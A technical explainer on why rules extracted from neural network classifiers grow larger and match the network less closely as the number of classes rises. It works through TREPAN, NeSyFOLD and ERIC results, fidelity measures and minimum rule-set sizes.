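# Why rules extracted from neural networks become harder to interpret as the number of classes grows

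## What it means to extract rules from a neural network

Rule extraction is a family of methods for approximating a trained neural network with if-then rules that a person can read. The networks are mostly classifiers, which take an input, such as a photograph, and compute a score for each of k possible labels, or classes. The classifier's answer is the class with the highest score. The network computes these scores through layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies the outputs of earlier units by weights set during training, adds the results and passes the sum through a fixed function. The weights determine every answer, but there may be millions of them, and a reader could rarely say what any single weight means.

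A rule has a form like "if a bed is visible and no bathtub is visible, the label is bedroom". Its "if" part consists of conditions, each of which tests a predicate, a named statement that is true or false of the input. *Symbolic Knowledge Extraction and Injection with Sub-symbolic Predictors* (Ciatto, Sabbatini and colleagues, 2025) reviews 132 extraction methods and defines extraction as producing a result that people can understand and that reflects the network's behaviour with high fidelity. Much of the difficulty of extracting rules for many classes comes from having to meet both requirements at once.

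Extracted rules let users find kinds of input that the network gets wrong, or gets right for ethically indefensible reasons. They also let users compare two networks trained for the same task, and they can replace a network if they match it closely enough. *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks* (Craven and Shavlik, 1995) adds that rules can aid scientific discovery, since a network may have learned a regularity in the data that no one had noticed. On the four problems Craven and Shavlik tested, trees extracted from the networks were more accurate than decision trees learned directly from the data, but less accurate than the networks themselves.

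### Querying the network or reading its units

Researchers usually classify extraction methods by how much of the network they use. Pedagogical methods treat it as a black box and use only its outputs. Decompositional methods examine its internal units. Eclectic methods are hybrids that examine the units but produce rules linking inputs directly to outputs. El Mekkaoui, Benabbou and Berrado (2023), in *Rule-Extraction Methods from Feedforward Neural Networks*, trace the field back to 1988 and count 81 distinct methods. Of these, 78 describe a network's behaviour as a whole and 3 explain single decisions.

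TREPAN, the algorithm in Craven and Shavlik's paper, is the standard pedagogical example. It builds a decision tree, a branching series of tests that ends in a label. The network first labels all the training examples, and the tree has to reproduce these labels, whether or not they are correct. TREPAN then grows the tree one node at a time, always at the node n with the largest value of

f(n) = reach(n) × (1 − fidelity(n)),

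where reach(n) is the estimated share of inputs that arrive at the node and fidelity(n) the estimated share of those on which tree and network agree. In other words, it works where disagreement is most common. To choose a test for that node it needs examples that arrive there, and deep in a tree the training data run thin. So TREPAN makes up new inputs that satisfy every test on the path to the node and has the network label them, until it has at least 1,000 examples to choose from. A branch ends when nearly all the examples in it share one label.

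A TREPAN tree also stops growing when it reaches a size set by the user, which was 15 internal nodes in the published experiments. Craven and Shavlik include this limit because in some domains only a very large tree would describe the network with high fidelity. A tree cut short by the limit matches the network less closely. On a heart-disease data set, the trees agreed with the network on 94.1% of test cases. *NN2Rules* (2022) instead produces a full list of rules that is as accurate as the network. The list is long, though, and shortening it makes it match the network less closely.

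A classical decompositional method searches for combinations of inputs that switch each unit on and writes each combination as a rule. It then merges the rules of successive layers until they connect the network's inputs to its outputs. The search is the weak point because a unit with n two-valued inputs can have 2ⁿ input combinations, which is more than a million for 20 inputs. El Mekkaoui and colleagues found that most of the methods they reviewed suit only shallow networks. *Bern2Edge* (2026) still sorts earlier work by whether it is decompositional, separating TREPAN from DeepRED, which uses decision trees to describe a deep network layer by layer. Some recent methods avoid chaining rules layer by layer. For example, *NEUROLOGIC* (Geng, Xing and colleagues, 2025) builds rules directly over units in whichever layer the user picks.

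Extracted rules can also take different forms. In an unordered rule set, each rule applies independently, so two rules may give the same input different labels, or no rule may apply. In a rule list, the rules are ordered, and the first one that applies determines the label. In a decision tree, each path from the root to an end point is a rule, and every input follows exactly one path. Ordering the rules in a list removes contradictions but makes them harder to interpret, as the next example shows.

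### A nine-rule list for three rooms

Padalkar, Wang and Gupta (2023), in *NeSyFOLD*, extract rule lists from convolutional networks, the kind of network long standard for images. The units of such a network that matter here are its filters, each of which responds to one kind of visual pattern wherever it occurs in the picture. For one experiment they trained a network to tell bathrooms, bedrooms and kitchens apart, using a training method called Elite BackProp. It makes a few filters respond strongly to each class and holds the others down. The appendix prints the list that came out, given here in words:

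1. If cabinet2 is active and ab1 does not hold, the label is kitchen.
2. If bed1 is active, bedroom.
3. If sink1_toilet1 is active, bathroom.
4. If wall2 is active, bathroom.
5. If cabinet1 is active, kitchen.
6. If bed2 is active, bedroom.
7. If wall1 is active, bathroom.
8. If work_surface1_kitchen_island1 is active, kitchen.
9. If cabinet1 is not active and bed1 is active, ab1 holds.

Every name except ab1 stands for a filter in the last convolutional layer. A program named each filter by taking the ten images that activated it most and comparing the regions where the filter responded with hand-drawn outlines of objects. If two objects scored almost equally, the name combines both. The number distinguishes filters that share a name.

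To classify a photograph, the network runs as usual up to its last convolutional layer, where each filter produces a grid of numbers. The method reduces each grid to one number that measures how strongly the filter responded overall. A threshold then turns this number into true or false, a step called binarisation. The threshold for each filter is 0.6 times its average strength over the training images plus 0.7 times the standard deviation. The rules then use these true or false values to classify the photograph, replacing the network's remaining layers.

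Suppose cabinet2 is the only active filter. Rule 1 requires that ab1 not hold, so the reader has to consult rule 9. Rule 9 requires bed1, which is inactive, so ab1 does not hold and the label is kitchen. In a bedroom with a wardrobe, suppose cabinet2 and bed1 are active but cabinet1 is not. Then ab1 holds and blocks rule 1, so rule 2 applies and the label is bedroom. Rule 9 is an exception rule ("ab" is short for "abnormal"). It can stop rule 1 from assigning a label but never assigns one itself. If cabinet1 is active as well as cabinet2, the exception does not apply, and the label is kitchen whether or not bed1 is active.

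Because the rules are read from the top, each one carries an unwritten condition that no rule above it applies. Even a rule as simple as rule 6, which labels a photograph with a bed as a bedroom, applies only when none of the first five does. A photograph in which both wall2 and bed2 are active is therefore labelled a bathroom if rules 1 to 3 do not apply. If none of the eight filters is active, no rule applies and the photograph gets no label.

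The names may also be misleading. All three kinds of room have walls, so Rule 4 makes sense only if the filter responds to a particular sort of wall, perhaps a tiled one. The name "wall2" does not indicate which sort.

Rule-set size is the total number of conditions in all the rules. Rules 1 and 9 have two conditions each, counting the reference to ab1 in rule 1, and the other seven have one each, for a total of 11. Padalkar and colleagues got an average of 16 over five runs on these three rooms, so the printed rule set is smaller than average.

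Craven and Shavlik instead measure a tree's size by the number of internal nodes and the number of symbols in its tests. TREPAN's tests can require that at least m out of n conditions hold. For example, "at least two of a, b and c" counts as three symbols. Written as ordinary rules, the same test takes three rules ("a and b", "a and c", and "b and c") with six conditions in total. Sizes are therefore comparable within one format, but only loosely across formats.

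### Accuracy, fidelity and faithfulness

Accuracy is the share of inputs that a model labels correctly, and it can be measured for both the network and the rules. Fidelity is the share of inputs on which the rules give the same label as the network, whether or not that label is correct. The two measures can differ widely, as an example with ten hypothetical photographs shows.

| Photograph | Correct label | Network | Rule set A | Rule set B |
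|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | bathroom | bathroom | bathroom | bathroom |
| 2 | bathroom | bathroom | bathroom | bathroom |
| 3 | bathroom | bathroom | bathroom | bathroom |
| 4 | bathroom | bedroom | bathroom | bedroom |
| 5 | bedroom | bedroom | bedroom | bedroom |
| 6 | bedroom | bedroom | bedroom | bedroom |
| 7 | bedroom | kitchen | bedroom | kitchen |
| 8 | kitchen | kitchen | kitchen | kitchen |
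| 9 | kitchen | kitchen | bedroom | kitchen |
| 10 | kitchen | kitchen | bathroom | kitchen |

The network and both rule sets have an accuracy of 80%. Rule set A corrects the network's two mistakes but makes two of its own, so it agrees with the network on only six photographs, a fidelity of 60%. It therefore describes the network poorly, despite being equally accurate. Rule set B matches the network on every photograph, including the two mistakes, so its fidelity is 100%.

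Even so, rule set B may describe the network wrongly. Suppose the network recognises bathrooms by white tiles, while rule set B tests for a toilet. Photographs 1 to 3 show both and the other seven show neither, so the network and rule set B give the same label to all ten. They would label a photograph of a toilet in a wooden hut differently. Faithfulness is the further requirement that the rules describe how the network arrives at its labels, and counting matching labels cannot establish it. A third rule set might test for tiles, as the network does, but with a threshold too strict for the faint tiles in photograph 3. It would be closer to how the network works than rule set B, but its fidelity would be lower, at 90%.

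In *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks*, Sawant and Krejčí (2026) object that rules extracted by methods like NeSyFOLD often approximate the boundary at which a network switches from one label to another, without showing what the network computes to get there. This objection seems half right for the nine-rule list. The list's conditions refer to real filters in the network, but a separate rule-learning algorithm produced the way they are combined, in order and with an exception. Nothing guarantees that the layers the list replaced did anything similar. It also remains unclear how each filter comes to respond to beds or cabinets.

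Researchers estimate fidelity on a sample of test inputs, so a fidelity of 95% applies only to inputs that resemble the test set. Wurm (2025), in *Checking extracted rules in Neural Networks*, proved that deciding whether a rule holds for a network on every possible input is co-NP-complete for networks built from the common ReLU units. A counterexample is easy to confirm once found, but no known procedure can rule out counterexamples quickly in every case, and most theorists doubt that such a procedure exists.

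### The claim, in three parts

The idea that extracted rules become harder to interpret as the number of classes grows combines three claims:

1. With more classes, the total size of the rule set rises.
2. With more classes, fidelity falls.
3. With more classes, each single rule becomes harder to make sense of.

Padalkar and colleagues make all three claims about their own method, but they measured only size and fidelity. For example, the average list from networks trained with Elite BackProp grew from 12 conditions with two classes to 65 with ten. Their evidence for the third claim is a remark in their appendix that the rule sets begin to make "less intuitive sense" as the number of classes increases, which they attribute to falling accuracy.

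The claims need separate tests because any of them can hold without the others. A list could double in length while every rule in it stayed as plain as rule 2, and a short list could be full of conditions like wall2. If a method limits the size of the rule set, as TREPAN does, the rules cannot grow past that limit, and any further difficulty lowers fidelity instead. If a method must reproduce the network exactly, the difficulty increases size instead. A figure for size therefore means little without the fidelity that goes with it. The fidelity expected by chance also falls as classes are added, since rules that guessed at random among equally common classes would match the network half the time with two classes and a tenth of the time with ten. Padalkar and colleagues base the claim that larger rule sets are harder to understand on experiments with human readers by Lage and colleagues.

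The number of classes, k, is the number of labels a network can output. A scenario is a distinct kind of situation the network has to handle, whether or not that situation has its own label. For example, nurseries with a cot, attic rooms with a mattress on the floor and bedsits with a row of kitchen cabinets all share the label "bedroom". The nine-rule list has three classes but eight rules that assign a label: three for kitchens, three for bathrooms and two for bedrooms. The ninth is an exception rule for a bed together with a cabinet, a combination that has no label. A network that only has to choose between "brake" and "do not brake" has two classes however many kinds of road, weather and obstacle it meets, but its rules may still need a condition for each kind.

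## What happens to extracted rules when classes are added

Padalkar and colleagues tested NeSyFOLD, the method that produced the nine-rule list, on problems with 2, 3, 5, 10 and 43 classes. The 2023 experiments used VGG16, a convolutional network from 2014, so the absolute figures are a poor guide to current image models. But they let us compare the size and fidelity of one method's rule sets as the number of classes grows.

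### From two rooms to 43 traffic signs

The first four problems use photographs from the Places collection. Padalkar and colleagues began with bathrooms and bedrooms, then added kitchens, then dining rooms and living rooms, and finally home offices, offices, waiting rooms, conference rooms and hotel rooms. Each kind of room had 4,000 training photographs. The 43-class problem uses German traffic signs, with a total of about 21,000 training images.

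For each problem, the researchers trained a network in the ordinary way and extracted a rule list. They then retrained the network with Elite BackProp and extracted a second list. The published figures are averages over five runs.

They compared both lists with ERIC, an older system that Townsend, Kasioumis and Inakoshi (2020) had tested on road scenes. ERIC also reduces each filter to true or false, using the filter's average strength on the training images as the threshold. It then builds decision trees from these values and turns each path through a tree into a rule. Because ERIC has no exception rules, each rule must include all its conditions. In the published road experiments, the rules averaged between five and six conditions.

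ERIC's code is proprietary, so Padalkar and colleagues copied its figures from its developers' papers instead of running it. Townsend and colleagues trained VGG16 from scratch in 2020, whereas Padalkar and colleagues started from a version already trained on ImageNet, a large photograph collection. The ERIC columns below therefore allow only a rough comparison.

| Problem | Network accuracy | ERIC fidelity | ERIC size | NeSyFOLD fidelity | NeSyFOLD size | With Elite BackProp: fidelity | With Elite BackProp: size |
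|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 rooms | 0.97 | 0.89 | 52 | 0.93 | 28 | 0.93 | 12 |
| 3 rooms | 0.94 | 0.82 | 118 | 0.85 | 49 | 0.87 | 16 |
| 5 rooms | 0.85 | 0.65 | 171 | 0.67 | 131 | 0.70 | 30 |
| 10 rooms | 0.70 | 0.39 | 208 | 0.46 | 131 | 0.49 | 65 |
| 43 signs | 0.98 | 0.73 | 626 | 0.75 | 418 | 0.85 | 99 |

Fidelity fell for all three methods at every step from two rooms to ten. Size also rose at every step, except that the lists from ordinary networks averaged 131 conditions for both five and ten rooms.

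The traffic signs fit the pattern for size but not for fidelity. The traffic-sign problem has more than four times as many classes as the ten-room problem, yet its rules matched the network much more often. The fidelity of 0.85 is uncertain because it has a spread of 0.13 across the five runs, while no other fidelity in the table has a spread above 0.04. But fidelity was at least 0.29 higher for the signs than for the ten rooms under every method, so the reversal looks reliable.

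The training method had a large effect on the size of the rule lists. With Elite BackProp, the list for 43 signs was shorter than the ordinary list for five rooms. Its lists also used fewer different filters, so a reader had fewer meanings to learn. The ordinary lists used 16 filters for two rooms, 84 for ten rooms and 206 for the signs, while the Elite BackProp lists used 8, 36 and 58.

### Conditions per class and agreement beyond guessing

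A rule list that covers ten classes can be expected to be larger than one that covers two. Dividing the list's size by the number of classes shows whether the rules for each class also became longer on average.

Fidelity needs an adjustment too, for the matches that guessing alone would produce. If f is the fidelity and the k classes are equally common, the corrected value is

(f − 1/k) / (1 − 1/k).

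The chance-corrected score is 0 for rules that guess and 1 for rules that always match. For ten rooms with Elite BackProp, it is (0.49 − 0.10) / 0.90, or 0.43.

| Problem | ERIC: size per class | NeSyFOLD: size per class | With Elite BackProp: size per class | ERIC: corrected fidelity | NeSyFOLD: corrected fidelity | With Elite BackProp: corrected fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 rooms | 26.0 | 14.0 | 6.0 | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.86 |
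| 3 rooms | 39.3 | 16.3 | 5.3 | 0.73 | 0.78 | 0.81 |
| 5 rooms | 34.2 | 26.2 | 6.0 | 0.56 | 0.59 | 0.63 |
| 10 rooms | 20.8 | 13.1 | 6.5 | 0.32 | 0.40 | 0.43 |
| 43 signs | 14.6 | 9.7 | 2.3 | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.85 |

With Elite BackProp, each room needed about six conditions regardless of the number of rooms, so total size grew roughly in proportion to the number of classes. Each sign needed only about two conditions. With both of the other methods, the number of conditions per class rose at first and then fell, and it was lower with ten rooms than with two.

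These results don't suggest that the size of the extracted rules explodes as classes are added. If each new class needed its own conditions to separate it from every earlier one, the total would grow roughly with the number of pairs of classes. Going from two rooms to ten raises the number of pairs from 1 to 45, but the Elite BackProp lists grew only about fivefold.

Guessing accounts for very little of the fall in fidelity on the rooms, since the corrected value still halves between two rooms and ten. On the signs, the corrected value is about the same as on two rooms. The correction assumes that all signs are equally common, which is not true but has little effect on the corrected value. If guessing matched the network 5% of the time instead of 2.3%, the corrected value would be 0.84.

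### Ten problems with three classes each

Whether a change from 16 conditions to 30 is large depends on how much size varies when k stays the same. Townsend and colleagues trained a network on each of the ten possible sets of three from five road scenes (desert road, driveway, forest road, highway and street), so their sets can be used to measure this variation. Padalkar and colleagues later ran NeSyFOLD on the same ten sets. The network accuracies in the table below are for Townsend and colleagues' networks.

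| Scenes | Network accuracy | ERIC size | NeSyFOLD fidelity | NeSyFOLD size | With Elite BackProp: fidelity | With Elite BackProp: size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| desert, forest, street | 0.95 | 127 | 0.94 | 26 | 0.92 | 7 |
| desert, driveway, street | 0.93 | 183 | 0.90 | 49 | 0.91 | 16 |
| desert, driveway, forest | 0.90 | 171 | 0.89 | 45 | 0.90 | 18 |
| forest, highway, street | 0.87 | 185 | 0.87 | 38 | 0.90 | 22 |
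| driveway, forest, street | 0.91 | 181 | 0.87 | 46 | 0.89 | 27 |
| desert, highway, street | 0.86 | 194 | 0.86 | 48 | 0.88 | 15 |
| desert, forest, highway | 0.82 | 196 | 0.85 | 82 | 0.85 | 22 |
| driveway, highway, street | 0.88 | 197 | 0.83 | 52 | 0.83 | 19 |
| desert, driveway, highway | 0.84 | 176 | 0.83 | 60 | 0.82 | 23 |
| driveway, forest, highway | 0.83 | 167 | 0.81 | 77 | 0.81 | 24 |

With three classes, the Elite BackProp lists ranged from 7 to 27 conditions, depending on the scenes chosen. The two-room list, at 12 conditions, falls within that range, and the five-room list, at 30, is barely above it. Only the ten-room list, at 65, is clearly too long to be explained by the choice of scenes. With ERIC, the choice of scenes might explain even the ten-room result, since that rule set had 208 conditions and the longest one for three road scenes had 197.

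Fidelity gives a firmer result. After correction for guessing, the Elite BackProp lists for three classes of road scene have fidelities from 0.72 to 0.88. Fidelity is lower for five classes of room (0.63) and lower still for ten (0.43), but it is 0.85 for 43 classes of sign.

The three sets with the lowest fidelity are the only three that contain both driveway and highway scenes, whether or not the network was trained with Elite BackProp. One hard pair of classes seems enough to lower fidelity by several points without any change in k.

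Less accurate networks do not always yield less accurate rules, though. The least accurate of Townsend and colleagues' networks, for desert, forest and highway, classified 81.5% of test photographs correctly, and ERIC's rules for it classified 81.4% correctly. For driveway, forest and street, the network was correct on 90.9% and the rules on only 69.6%. NeSyFOLD did not perform unusually badly on those three scenes, so the loss probably comes more from ERIC, or from the particular network, than from the photographs.

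### What else changed between the problems

Network accuracy fell from 0.97 with two rooms to 0.70 with ten, so the number of classes was not the only thing that changed. Low accuracy does not have to mean low fidelity, but here the two went together. Padalkar and colleagues give network accuracies for six scene problems (the four sets of rooms and two of the road sets), and these rank in the same order by network accuracy as by the fidelity of the Elite BackProp lists.

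Dividing the rules' accuracy by the network's adjusts for the weaker network. With Elite BackProp, the rules kept 95% of the network's accuracy on two room classes, 91% on three, 79% on five and 63% on ten, compared with 87% on the signs. As room classes were added, the rules' accuracy therefore fell by a larger proportion than the network's.

The added rooms were also easy to mistake for rooms already in the set. A hotel room looks much like a bedroom, and a home office much like an office. With only one set of five rooms and one of ten, the results cannot show what would have happened with ten rooms that were easy to tell apart.

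The training data for the rules changed as well. For every problem but one, the rule learner was trained on all the training photographs. For ten rooms, Padalkar and colleagues gave it only the 10% of photographs in each class that the network scored highest, or about 400 per room, because the network's filters had learned the ten rooms poorly. They report that this raised both accuracy and fidelity, so fidelity on ten rooms would have been lower than 0.49 if they had used all the photographs. The selection probably also shortened the list of rules, since high-scoring photographs are likely to include fewer of the odd cases that require extra rules and exceptions. This may be part of the reason the ordinary list was no longer for ten rooms than for five.

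Padalkar and colleagues also changed three settings. The first, "ratio", limits how many wrong photographs a rule may match for every right one before its exceptions are applied. They set it to 0.8 for two and three rooms, 5 for five rooms, 10 for ten rooms and 5 for the signs.

The limits of 5 and 10 are loose enough to allow a useless condition, one that is true of every photograph, at the top of the list. With k equally common classes, this condition matches k − 1 wrong photographs for every right one, which is 4 with five rooms and 9 with ten. The limit of 0.8 excludes it with two or three rooms. A rule that starts with such a loose condition needs exceptions to correct it, and exceptions add conditions.

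The two sets of road scenes were the only ones of the ten to use a ratio of 5 instead of 0.8. Without Elite BackProp, their rule lists were the longest of the ten, with 82 and 77 conditions. Their Elite BackProp lists were of typical length. The higher ratio may not be the only reason for the long lists, because Townsend and colleagues' networks were also least accurate on those two sets, and Padalkar and colleagues may have raised the ratio because the scenes were hard.

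The second setting, "tail", is the smallest number of training examples that a rule may cover. The published values are 0.005 for most problems, 0.004 for five rooms and 0.001 for the signs, so it must be a share, but Padalkar and colleagues do not say of what. If it is a share of all the training examples, it forces coarser rules for each class as k grows. With two rooms, 0.5% of the 8,000 photographs is 40, or 1% of one class. With ten rooms, the rule learner was given about 4,000 photographs, and 0.5% of them is 20, or 5% of one class. A type of bedroom that made up 3% of all bedrooms could then have its own rule with two rooms but not with ten.

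That would keep both size and fidelity low. But it cannot be the main reason for the poor match on ten rooms, because under the same interpretation a rule for the signs had to cover about 21 images, roughly 4% of an average class, and fidelity there was high. If the tail is instead a share of each class, the problem does not arise.

The third setting is the number of filters that Elite BackProp reserves for each class, which was 5 for up to five rooms and 20 for ten rooms and the signs. The number of different filters in the lists rose only from 8 to 12 between two and five rooms, then tripled to 36 at ten. Some of that jump may come from the higher setting. The steady figure of six conditions per room may therefore be partly coincidence, since it reflects several influences that could have pushed size in different directions.

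### How the printed lists grow

Padalkar and colleagues also print example rule lists for two, three and five rooms, one from an ordinary network and one from a network trained with Elite BackProp in each case. In the lists from ordinary networks, the added conditions are mostly in exception rules, which increase from 1 for two rooms to 14 for three and 50 for five. The number of rules that assign a label changes little, from 8 to 12 to 9. The Elite BackProp lists have 2, 1 and 11 exception rules.

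Exceptions can have their own exceptions, which makes a single rule slow to check. The five-room list from the network trained with Elite BackProp contains a rule that assigns "dining room" if a cabinet filter is active and exception 8 does not hold. Exception 8 depends on exception 7, which depends on 6, and so on down to 4. A reader may have to follow the whole chain to know whether the rule applies. In the printed three-room list from the same kind of training, no rule has more than one level of exceptions. This is some evidence for the third claim, that single rules become harder to understand. However, it comes from only one list per problem, and the looser ratio for five rooms may have produced many of the exceptions.

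The printed rules also have oddities largely unrelated to k. In the ordinary two-room list, one rule assigns "bathroom" if the filter bed3 is inactive, and the next assigns "bedroom" on the same condition. The second rule can never apply, because the first has already classified every input that meets the condition.

In both five-room lists, cabinets point to a dining room, while chairs and tables point to a kitchen. These rules would all make sense if the names "kitchen" and "dining room" were swapped. Someone may have swapped them by mistake when matching class numbers to class names. If so, the lists are hard to read partly because of a clerical error.

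### Two hundred species of bird

Newer experiments do not always vary the number of classes. Boutay and Bologna (2025), for example, extract rules from convolutional networks on three benchmarks (handwritten digits, small photographs of objects, and facial expressions). These benchmarks differ in their images at least as much as in their number of classes, so comparing results across them would not isolate the effect of adding classes.

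Baugh, Cingillioglu and Russo (2023), in *Neuro-symbolic Rule Learning in Real-world Classification Tasks*, used up to 200 classes. Their data describe birds by yes-or-no attributes marked by human annotators, and they made classification problems from the first 3, 10, 15, 20, 25, 50 and 100 species and from all 200. The network's inputs are the attributes, not the photographs. Unlike the networks in the room experiments, it is designed to be converted into rules. Units in its first layer act like "and", joining several attributes into one combination, and units in its second layer act like "or", so the output for a species is true if any of its combinations holds.

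When a network has more than two classes, ordinary training only requires that the correct class get the highest score, while rules require each class to be definitely true or false. Baugh and colleagues give an example with scores of −2, 1.5 and 3. An ordinary classifier gives the third class a probability of 81% and picks it. But if any score above zero counts as true, the second and third classes are both true, and the rules give two labels.

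One method adds an extra layer during training that makes each class true only if all the others are false. If two classes are true at once, the layer makes both false, and training pushes the network to correct the mistake. After training, the method removes the layer and sets the weights that hardly matter to zero. It then trains the remaining weights a little further, rounds each one to "required", "forbidden" or "ignored", and reads the rules from the result.

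Baugh and colleagues report that their networks classified about as well as ordinary neural networks, including when they had to distinguish all 200 species. FastLAS, a program that learns rules directly from the data without a neural network, failed with 200 species. A large number of labels therefore doesn't by itself make a rule-based classifier fail.

However, Baugh and colleagues made the birds unusually easy to describe. Annotators often disagreed about a bird's attributes, so the researchers gave all birds of a species the same description, based on the typical answer for each attribute. The network therefore cannot distinguish a young bird from an adult of the same species. Each class contains a single scenario, whereas bedrooms vary far more, and one rule per species is enough as long as no two species share a description. The vocabulary also grew slowly, from 34 attributes for 3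 species to 112 for 200, so the number of attributes little more than tripled while the number of species rose 67-fold.

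## Why more classes need more rules

A rule set can output a label only if at least one of its rules contains that label, so the minimum number of rules rises with the number of classes. The bird rules, with one per species, are about as few as possible.

### The smallest possible rule set

The argument has four steps:

1. Each rule assigns one label.
2. Every class that the rules ever output therefore needs at least one rule.
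3. One class can serve as the default, the label for any input to which no other rule applies. Its rule needs no conditions.
4. Every other rule needs at least one condition, since a rule without conditions would apply to every input.

So rules that output k classes contain at least k − 1 conditions.

Step 2 allows an exception, because the rules may never output some classes. A TREPAN tree with the published limit of 15 internal nodes has at most 16 leaves, or end points, so with 43 traffic signs to classify, it would never output at least 27 of them. Methods that learn rules directly from data also leave classes out. Yang and van Leeuwen (2024), in *Probabilistic Truly Unordered Rule Sets*, compared nine such methods on 31 data sets. One method, CLASSY, learns rule lists whose rules give a probability for each class. On a heart-disease data set with five classes, its lists averaged 2.6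 rules plus a default rule, so on average at most 3.6 classes could ever be ranked most likely. The rarest class made up 4% of the 303 records, and a learner loses little accuracy by ignoring a class that rare.

Decision trees have a higher minimum. A tree starts as a single leaf, and each yes-or-no split turns one leaf into two, so a tree with k leaves has k − 1 splits. A diagram of the tree shows each split once, but writing the tree out as rules repeats many of them. Each leaf becomes a rule with one condition for every split above it, so the split at the top of the tree appears in all k rules. A leaf's depth is the number of splits above it, so the total number of conditions is the sum of the leaves' depths.

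This sum is smallest when the leaf depths are as equal as possible. If the deepest leaves are at depth d and another leaf is at depth s, at least two levels higher, we can move two of the deepest leaves that share a parent under the shallow leaf. Their old parent becomes a leaf at depth d − 1, the shallow leaf stops being a leaf, and the two moved leaves are now at depth s + 1. The sum changes by s − d + 1, which is negative, so the original tree did not have the smallest sum.

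In the smallest tree, every leaf is therefore at depth m or m + 1, where m is log₂ k rounded down. To build this tree, start with a full tree of 2ᵐ leaves, all at depth m, and split k − 2ᵐ of them. Each of these splits replaces a rule of m conditions with two rules of m + 1, which adds m + 2 conditions. The total is

m × 2ᵐ + (k − 2ᵐ)(m + 2) = km + 2(k − 2ᵐ).

For ten classes, m is 3. Six rules have three conditions each and four have four, which makes 34 conditions in total. The total is 2 for two classes, 237 for 43 and 9,976 for 1,000. These totals are close to k log₂ k, which is 33 for ten classes and 9,966 for 1,000.

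### How the minimum depends on the form of the rules

The same classifier can have very different sizes depending on how its rules are written. Suppose a post office assigns parcels to ten price bands by weight alone, with nine thresholds between the bands. A balanced tree, written out as rules, has 34 conditions, but many are redundant. For example, a path might test whether a parcel weighs less than 10 kg, then less than 5 kg, then at least 4 kg, and the second test makes the first unnecessary. Removing the redundant conditions leaves 18, because the lightest and heaviest bands need one limit each and the other eight need two. A rule list checked in order needs only nine conditions. Its rules read "if the parcel weighs less than 1 kg, band 1", then "if it weighs less than 2 kg, band 2", and so on, with the heaviest band as the default.

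| Classes | Balanced tree written as rules | The same rules without redundant conditions | Rule list with a default |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 10 | 34 | 18 | 9 |
| 43 | 237 | 84 | 42 |
| 1,000 | 9,976 | 1,998 | 999 |

The figure of about k log₂ k is therefore a minimum only for trees with every path written out in full. Yang and van Leeuwen note that a path can contain conditions that exclude no further examples and are there only because of the tree's structure. In their experiment on handwritten digits, which has ten classes, the paths of two standard tree methods, C4.5 and CART, averaged more than nine conditions, while rules from their own method, TURS, averaged 4.6.

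A rule list also reaches its minimum if every class except the default has a predicate that is true only of that class. If only bathrooms have toilets, only bedrooms have beds and only kitchens have ovens, then three one-condition rules and a default are enough for four kinds of room. However, this approach requires more predicates. Ten yes-or-no predicates can give each of 1,000 classes its own combination, since 2¹⁰ is 1,024, but each unordered rule then needs conditions on nearly all ten. With 999 single-class predicates, each rule needs only one condition, but the reader has to learn what all 999 predicates mean.

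Elite BackProp reserves a few filters for each class, which pushes the network towards markers. This could be why its lists for 43 signs average 99 conditions, compared with 237 for the smallest tree. That is still more than the minimum of 43 for a list with no default.

### Only neighbouring classes need separating

A rule for one class must exclude every other class. A set of k classes contains k(k − 1)/2 pairs, which is 45 pairs for ten classes and 903 for 43. If every pair needed its own condition in the rules of both classes, ten classes would need 90 conditions and 43 would need 1,806. The number of conditions would then grow roughly with the square of the number of classes.

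The total number of conditions usually grows more slowly because one condition can rule out many classes at once. "A bed is visible" separates bedrooms from kitchens, bathrooms and offices. The rule for bedrooms needs further conditions only to exclude the classes that remain, such as hotel rooms. If at most n such classes remain for each class and excluding each one takes one extra condition, k classes need at most about k(n + 1) conditions in total, which is proportional to k as long as n stays the same.

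Whether n, the number of close neighbours per class, stays the same as classes are added depends on the predicates. A price band for parcels has at most two neighbours, however many bands there are. Classes of photographs described by hundreds of filters have no such limit, and any class may be close to any other. A new class may also require changes to old rules. For example, if someone adds hotel rooms to a set that already contains bedrooms, the hotel rooms need their own rules and the bedroom rules need a new condition. The rule lists for rooms grew roughly in proportion to the number of classes, which would fit a stable n, but Padalkar and colleagues did not count neighbours.

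*Round Robin Rule Learning* (Fürnkranz, 2001) uses six classes, drawn as clusters of points on a plane, to illustrate how a class becomes harder to separate when more classes surround it. A single straight line can separate any of the 15 pairs, but one line is not always enough to separate a class from the other five combined. A cluster in the middle needs boundaries on several sides. If-then rules may need to be more complex still, because a condition usually tests one quantity at a time, and it takes several such conditions to follow a slanting line.

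### People and no grass, therefore street

A rule for one class can depend heavily on what the other classes are. Townsend and colleagues used ERIC to extract rules from a network that distinguished desert roads, forest roads and streets. One rule was "if people are visible and no grass is visible, the label is street". This describes streets poorly, because people gather in many places without grass, and some empty streets have grass verges. The rule worked because the photographs of desert and forest roads rarely showed people.

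The network seems to have relied on the same shortcut. Townsend and colleagues show a photograph of a forest road, with people and no grass, that both the network and the rules labelled a street. One shared mistake is weak evidence, but we would expect it if the rule describes the network rather than being an accident of the extraction.

Now add railway platforms as a fourth class. Platforms have people and usually no grass, so the old rule would label them streets. One repair is to replace it with two rules:

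- If people are visible, no grass is visible and no railway track is visible, the label is street.
- If people are visible, no grass is visible and a railway track is visible, the label is railway platform.

The rules now contain six conditions instead of two, although streets look the same as before. If tracks appear only at platforms, the second rule can be just "if a railway track is visible", which reduces the total to four. But if some streets have tram lines, the rules need another predicate, perhaps a platform edge.

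A rule list can fix this with fewer conditions. The rule "If a railway track is visible, the label is railway platform" goes at the top, and the street rule stays as it was, for a total of three conditions. However, like the later rules in the nine-rule list, the street rule now has an unwritten condition, that no track is visible.

Railway platforms do not look much like streets to a person, but they share the two features the rule happens to use. Another ERIC rule assigns "desert road" when there is grass and none of three tree filters is active. Townsend and colleagues point out that fields have grass and no trees, so adding fields as a class would break this rule too.

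In practice, someone would have to train a new network on the four classes and extract new rules from it, rather than patch the old ones. The new network might use different filters and lead to different rules. The original network may not have a filter for railway tracks, since nothing in its training required one. The repair shows what any rules for the four classes must distinguish, but extracted rules may use other predicates to do so.

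The example also counts against the claim that each rule becomes harder to understand as classes are added. "People and no grass" is a short but strange description of a street. With fifty kinds of place to distinguish, a rule for streets would probably have to mention shopfronts, kerbs or rows of houses, which would make it longer but closer to what people mean by a street.

### One tree, ten rule sets or forty-five

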